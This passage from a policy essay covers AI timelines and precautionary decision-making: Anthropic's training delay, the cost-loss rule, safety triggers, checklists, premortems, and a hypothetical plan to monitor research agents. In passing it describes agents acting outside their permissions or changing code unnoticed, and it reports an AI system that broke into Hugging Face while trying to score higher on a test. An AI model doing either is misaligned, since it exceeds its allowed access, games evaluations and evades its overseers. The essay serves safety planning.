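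| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The six-week training delay, by contrast, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, because Anthropic's research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect, and all these medians come from very wide ranges.

The six-week delay is better judged by whether security and alignment have improved by January than by the three days it postpones AI, since postponement wasn't its main purpose. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are in a good position to check this. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model weights much harder to steal, that could matter more than the postponement.

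One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished training one set of models and had other work for its computers anyway. Others took the announcement more seriously, one because such a public false claim would invite a whistleblower. The timing fits several motives. Lotz notes that the essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, and that pressure for new restrictions was building in Washington. A company that expects regulation gains by helping to write it, though holding back a product isn't an obvious way to please new shareholders.

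Amodei had long held a short timeline without slowing down, so that belief alone clearly didn't cause these decisions. What changed was the evidence about the present, from the acceleration and the incident. The 14-day wait does depend on a belief about timing, because it makes little sense unless AI is close to improving itself without human help. The training delay depends on it less, because a company whose security isn't good enough for its next model should fix that first, even if transformative AI is 20 years away.

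The same belief better explains why Amodei won't stop altogether. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also says that he would stop if he came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He still wants America to maintain its export controls, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills on chips that he supports. This is a milder form of Aschenbrenner's argument about the lead, since a country that is further ahead has more room to slow down.

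Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, made a numerical case for staying in the race. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI first and a 60% chance if somebody else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, staying in rather than stopping alone raises the overall chance from 60% to about 67%. But this assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the others hurry. If its presence lowers everyone's chances of a good outcome by more than seven percentage points, Anthropic does more harm by competing than by leaving. Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that the safety practices are nowhere near good enough to justify this. Every company's chief executive can also believe that their own company is the one with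 the 80% chance, and if they all do, they will all keep racing.

Lifland and his colleagues have short timelines too, but they want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. They think learning how to make superintelligence safe would take many years, not one or two, and America's lead is far shorter than that. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, they would resume development as slowly as they could without losing. They disagree with Amodei about how hard alignment is and whether China would make a deal, so better timeline forecasts wouldn't resolve the dispute.

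A company's spending is another test of what it believes. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the interviewer asks whether Anthropic is spending too little on computing power for a company that expects "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. The question is fair, but cautious spending doesn't prove that the forecast is insincere, because customers may take years to pay for what the AI can do. A company that borrows on the assumption that the AI will arrive early could go bankrupt before the revenue comes.

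### What officials believe

According to the Marketing AI Institute, the journalist Ezra Klein said in early 2025 that person after person from AI companies and government had been telling him AGI was about to arrive. His account shows that some officials believed this, or had heard it from people who did, but it can't show how many.

Members of Congress who take AGI seriously don't agree on what to do. *What Washington Says About AGI* classes Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, as a believer whose only concern is losing the race to China. He sees that as a reason to go faster. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, also thinks of AGI partly as a problem about China, but he would hold both countries to the same standard. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that he said at a House committee hearing on the Chinese Communist Party that neither American nor Chinese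 AI should come out "until we know it's safe".

Some officials act without first settling when AGI will arrive. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together policymakers, including two members of Congress, and experts from research institutes and industry. They broadly agreed that more capable and independent AI posed serious risks, despite uncertain timelines and disagreement over what AGI meant. They then looked for "no regrets" actions, much as Clark had. But people who accept an invitation to such a meeting are probably more worried than their colleagues.

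The same caution applies to the best survey, whose main report is *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed national security professionals about AI's timelines and risks in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In a discussion of the results, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, one speaker says that 70% of the respondents thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons. The speaker was surprised to find more agreement on this than among biologists. Someone who holds that view can think AI is already an emergency without expecting transformative AI soon.

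Officials also often get their timelines from AI companies, which know the most about how fast AI is improving but stand to gain if the government hurries to help them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a policy exercise in which participants had to respond to a Chinese national AI project and to an American company that asked for government support. The company based its request on technical claims about what its AI could do, and the participants had to decide whether to believe them. They often recommended investment and looser energy rules, which would speed the company up. An exercise can't show what a real cabinet would do, but real officials face the same difficulty in judging companies' claims.

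The White House has acted on AI safety without accepting a short timeline, at least in public. On 21 September 2026, Trump said that robots wouldn't be attacking humans any time soon and promised to speed AI up, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by the end of the month he had signed an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. His government also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The accord is voluntary and the hotline requires little of either country, so a president who thinks the danger is remote could agree to both. Agreeing to pause the most advanced research would be much stronger evidence that he thinks the danger is near.

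## How can people act fast without deciding worse?

The mayor beside the volcano was right to act on a 20% chance of an eruption, because moving people cost so much less than an eruption would. Weather forecasters use a general version of this reasoning, the cost-loss rule. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when

probability of needing it > C / L

If preparing costs $2 and prevents a loss of $20, it is worth doing when the chance of the danger is above 10%. Somebody who is 85% sure that the danger won't come should still prepare, because that leaves a 15% chance that it will.

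Salting a road takes an hour, but many AI safety measures take months or years to start working. Anyone who waits until the danger is obvious will go without the measure for that long. The rule for slow measures is therefore to prepare when the probability of needing the measure within this lead time is above C/L.

This needs a correction if the danger could arrive before even an immediate start would help. Suppose a testing laboratory takes six months to set up, and the government won't reconsider the idea for a year. Starting now gives people protection they would otherwise lack from month 6 to month 18, so the relevant probability is that the danger arrives in those twelve months. The government needs something quicker for the first six months.

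None of this requires believing in a short timeline. Ord's median is 2038, but he still gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, which is exactly the threshold in the first example. Someone who puts the chance at 12% and someone who puts it at 60% should both take every precaution that costs less than 12% of the loss it prevents. They disagree only about precautions that cost between 12% and 60% of the loss, such as a limit on AI training that costs 8 to prevent a loss of 20.

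The rule is easy to abuse because almost any precaution passes if the loss is human extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and adds that people tend to underestimate the harm done by excessive precaution, since nobody can count the research that a bad law discouraged. But L is only the loss the precaution would prevent. If a measure cuts the risk of catastrophe by a thousandth, L is a thousandth of the loss from the catastrophe, and the same staff and money might do more elsewhere.

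The rule also assumes that people comply with warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004) modelled the case where false alarms make people less likely to comply, and found that it can be better to warn only at a probability somewhat above C/L. A safety team that can protect its own servers can act at 10%, but if it has to persuade ten other teams each time, it may do better to wait for stronger evidence before warning them.

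### Policies that don't depend on the date

In an April 2026 paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when AI arrives. Large language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. Some policies are worth having on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking their progress and forums for international coordination. Others make sense only on particular timelines, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements if AI will come soon, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it won't.

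They recommend prioritizing the first kind and basing the others on different evidence. Security measures should depend on what AI systems can do, even before those systems go on sale, while help for workers can depend on measured effects on jobs and wages. Support for AI research and infrastructure should continue regardless of the forecasts.

That last recommendation, like the chip factories on Clark's "no regret" list, appeals only to people who want AI to advance faster. The advice about workers is more urgent than it sounds, because Sarma and colleagues think retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up. A government that waits for job losses before starting would not have them ready for the first people who lose their jobs.

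The main objection to favouring policies that suit any timeline is that they may be too weak if AI comes early. Suppose, with invented figures, that more government testing does 4 units of good if AI arrives early and 6 if it arrives late, while an emergency limit on training does 12 units of good if AI arrives early but 3 units of harm if it arrives late. Testing is then the better choice until the chance of early arrival passes 53%. Lifland and colleagues' estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028 fall on both sides of 53%, so with these payoffs they would disagree about which policy to choose.

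Some policies in the first group may also take too long. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they describe may not be ready in time if the shortest credible timelines are right, so they suggest starting immediately with whatever people can do quickly. A new testing institute that needs three years to hire its staff is useful on most timelines, but not if AI arrives in two years.

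A government can adopt the weak policy while preparing the strong one. It can expand testing now and also draft the law for an emergency limit, decide who would enforce it and rehearse how. Drafting the law is cheap and useful on nearly any timeline, which isn't true of the limit itself. The government then has to decide what evidence would bring the limit into force.

### Choosing the trigger in advance

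London's flood planners don't know how fast the sea will rise this century, so their Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects 1.42 million people, sets out several possible responses. They work backwards from the date when each response would have to be ready. They check the sea level, the state of the defences and other indicators every five years and update the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists several dates that moved in the first full update, in 2023.

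| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade defences upstream of the Thames Barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Time needed to plan upgrades downstream | 5 years | 10–15 years |

The Barrier is a row of gates across the river that close against high tides. Its successor must be working by 2070, so a decision in 2040 leaves 30 years for planning, approval and construction. In 2012 the planners favoured two options, but the costs and benefits of the alternatives have since become more similar, so the planners are keeping all of them open and will reassess them by 2030. They could move the dates without abandoning the plan, and they didn't need everyone to agree about sea level in 2012.

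The last row of the table shows that the planners misjudged how long their own work would take. The deadline for the downstream upgrades is still 2040, but planning that could once have waited until 2035 now has to start by 2030 at the latest, even before anyone allows for construction. The plan is also too new for anyone to know whether it prevents floods better than a fixed schedule would. And flood planners have far more time to notice their mistakes than people making decisions about AI do. The Thames reviews are five years apart, while METR concluded that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled in about a year.

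AI companies already use triggers of a sort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their "if-then commitments", which are promises to add particular safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of capability. For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, the company would add security, restrict access to the model and monitor its use.

The triggers are much vaguer than a sea level. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had set them ad hoc and often relied on private tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed one. The same model could meet OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks without meeting Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much extra harm to expect. Anthropic, which had said it would work out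 a cyber threshold later, dropped the category from its policy in February 2026 but still tests for the capability.

Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger for AI that automates AI research, based on whether a new model breaks the past trend in measured progress. This trigger would at least be the same for every company, but like other benchmark trends, it would lag behind the research.

Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to last for years, but no single achievement changed policy dramatically. People dispute what each achievement means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues prefer triggers that prompt a reassessment, for instance when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks or when it automates more than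 half of AI research.

A reassessment is also much easier to postpone than an automatic response. A sensible compromise is to make small steps automatic and leave large ones to a meeting. A small step does little harm if the trigger is a false alarm, and otherwise gives people some protection while they debate the larger ones.

### Small steps before large ones

It is easy to calculate the benefit of splitting a decision, as American officials could have done with the swine flu vaccine in 1976. Suppose a measure costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 20, and the chance of needing it is 30%. Paying for all of it now loses 4 on average, so the cost-loss rule says no. But suppose a first stage costing 1 makes it possible to finish the job later for 9, once it is clear whether the danger is real. Then the expected gain is

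0.3 × (20 − 9) − 1 = 2.3

If there are no false alarms, the first stage is worthwhile even when the evidence would reveal the danger early enough in only about a third of cases. If the evidence would nearly always come too late, the first stage is a waste of money, and the only choice is between taking the whole measure and doing nothing. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends the cost-loss rule to weather forecasts that improve as the day approaches. It likewise compares the benefit of acting now with how much better the next forecast will be.

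Anthropic's six-week training delay is a step of this kind with a review date. Amodei said that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company can resume training whenever it likes, though it can't recover the six weeks. It also judges its own progress. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that earlier temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify, not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

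Small steps aren't always reversible. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends that governments treat AI policies as provisional and plan from the start how to revise or withdraw them. But it also points out that early measures can set a course that is hard to change later. A temporary licensing system, for example, creates licensed companies that will want to keep it. An expiry date helps because someone then has to argue for continuing the system.

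### Thinking done beforehand

Time pressure makes people look at less information, so it helps if they have done some of the thinking already. When a patient has a cardiac arrest or massive bleeding during surgery, the team has to remember many steps at once, in an emergency that each clinician may rarely see. *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga et al., 2013) tested 17 surgical teams in 106 simulated crises. Each team handled half its crises with checklists and half from memory, in random order. The teams missed 23% of the essential steps from memory and 6% with checklists, and every team did better with checklists.

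The benefit of checklists seems to depend on whether people already know how to carry out the steps. Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues (2021), in *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, ran 100 simulated emergencies at 22 Swedish primary care centres, where some teams had large checklist posters on the wall. The checklists sped up only one of ten treatments, and with ten comparisons that could easily be luck. Staff had trouble with the steps themselves, using an adrenaline injector wrongly 28 out of 37 times, sometimes upside down, and often struggling to find the glucose.

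Practice may have helped more than the posters. After the first emergency, the staff received feedback and could try out their own equipment. The median time to give oxygen fell from 186 seconds in the first emergency to 96 in the second, though the two emergencies were different. Both trials used simulations, like most research on crisis checklists, so the effect on real patients is less certain.

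An AI company could write a similar checklist for when it discovers an agent acting outside its permissions. The list would assign people to cut off the agent's access, preserve the records and tell the other companies affected. It won't be much use if nobody has ever cut off an agent's access. It also can't help with a problem nobody understands, as Salamon's second test would suggest.

People can hold a premortem to find the gaps in a plan. Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, described the method in 2007. A leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly, and everyone writes down possible reasons alone. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager. The manager later uses the list to improve the plan. Nobody looks disloyal for criticising the plan, because the exercise requires everyone to do it.

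Supporters' frequent claim that premortems make people 30% better at identifying what could go wrong comes from a 1989 experiment. According to *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, the experiment counted the reasons people gave but didn't check whether they were any good. Later evidence is better but still limited. In 2016, Gallop and Bischoff gave teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. Teams that used a premortem found more risks that expert judges rated as both original and plausible than teams that brainstormed. Some of these risks had been missed in the real project.

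Premortems can also work when time is short. In *Improving Planning*, a thesis on the method, 52 army cadets planned and carried out six field exercises under time pressure. Teams made fewer errors and got stuck on one idea less often when they used a premortem than when they used the army's standard review, and they took no longer.

Imagining failure doesn't always lead people to do anything about it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) tested 2,345 people who were predicting sports results or pursuing their own goals. A premortem made them less confident, but it also led them to blame more of the imagined failure on bad luck and other things outside their control, and they did no more to improve their results. The participants were individuals, so a team with a manager taking notes may do better. But an AI company's staff could easily fill a page with ways a rival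 might force them to hurry. The company would be wise to require that each reason come with a change the staff could make themselves. It would also help to hold the premortem early, since the Israeli scouts thought worse of someone who objected close to a deadline.

### One safety team's plan

Suppose a company lets AI agents do research on its own systems. Its safety team worries that if agents can work alone for long enough, they could change important code without anyone noticing. The remedy is to run the agents in a separate computing environment where a monitor checks every change.

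| | The team's choice |
|---|---|
| Danger level | Agents reliably complete tasks that take a person 80 hours |
| Lead time | 8 months to build the environment, plus up to 3 months before a quarterly test shows that agents have passed the trigger |
| Trigger | Agents reliably complete 12-hour tasks |
| First step | A person approves every change agents make to important code, and engineers start on the environment |
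| Review date | Three months after the first step |

The team finds the trigger by working backwards from the danger level. The length of task that agents can complete has been doubling every four months, so in 11 months it would grow by a factor of 2^(11/4), or 6.7. Dividing the danger level of 80 hours by 6.7 gives a trigger of about 12 hours.

The first step slows research, a loss of 2 for the company, but would prevent damage of 20. The team puts the chance of that damage at 15%, which is above the 10% threshold, so the step is worth taking. The company can end the approvals in a day if they prove unnecessary. At the review, it will drop them if progress has slowed enough to put the danger level more than a year away. Otherwise the approvals continue, and the directors decide whether to bar agents from longer tasks until the environment is ready. If nobody holds the review, the approvals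 stay in force.

Before adopting the plan, the team holds a premortem, in which members imagine that the plan has failed and write down why. One engineer writes that the only person who could shut down the agents was on holiday. The team adds a deputy to its emergency checklist and has both of them practise.

If progress speeds up so that the length of task agents can complete doubles every two months, they will go from 12 hours to 80 in about five and a half months. But the environment won't be ready until 8–11 months after they pass the trigger, so human approvals will be the only protection for about two and a half to five and a half months. The trigger should have been under two hours, which the agents may have passed long before the team wrote its plan. The team therefore has to recalculate the trigger at every review, and its first step has to offer some protection from the day it starts.

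Waiting for an incident means acting even later. OpenAI paused its model training after an AI system broke into the company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Managers find it hard to dispute an incident, but by then the damage has happened.

The plan can also fail when the trigger is well timed. Suppose agents pass the 12-hour mark two weeks before the company is due to release a product, and a rival has just released a better one. The managers now estimate that the approvals would cost 8, not 2. That raises the threshold to 40%, so the team's 15% no longer justifies the approvals. The managers may be estimating honestly, but they are counting all of the company's lost sales and only its own share of the damage. If an accident would also do 180 units of harm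 to other people, the threshold is 4% and the approvals should go ahead. The managers could also decide that the test was too easy and replace it with one on which the agents manage only nine hours.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that companies can change their safety promises without anyone's permission. When one company weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. The team can make the trigger harder to ignore by giving the test to outside evaluators before anyone knows the result, and by requiring a named executive to sign any decision to override the trigger and send the evaluators the reasons. A determined company could still go ahead. Anterola and colleagues think outsiders could begin auditing a common set of thresholds now, but enforcing them would take an oversight body with the power to impose consequences.
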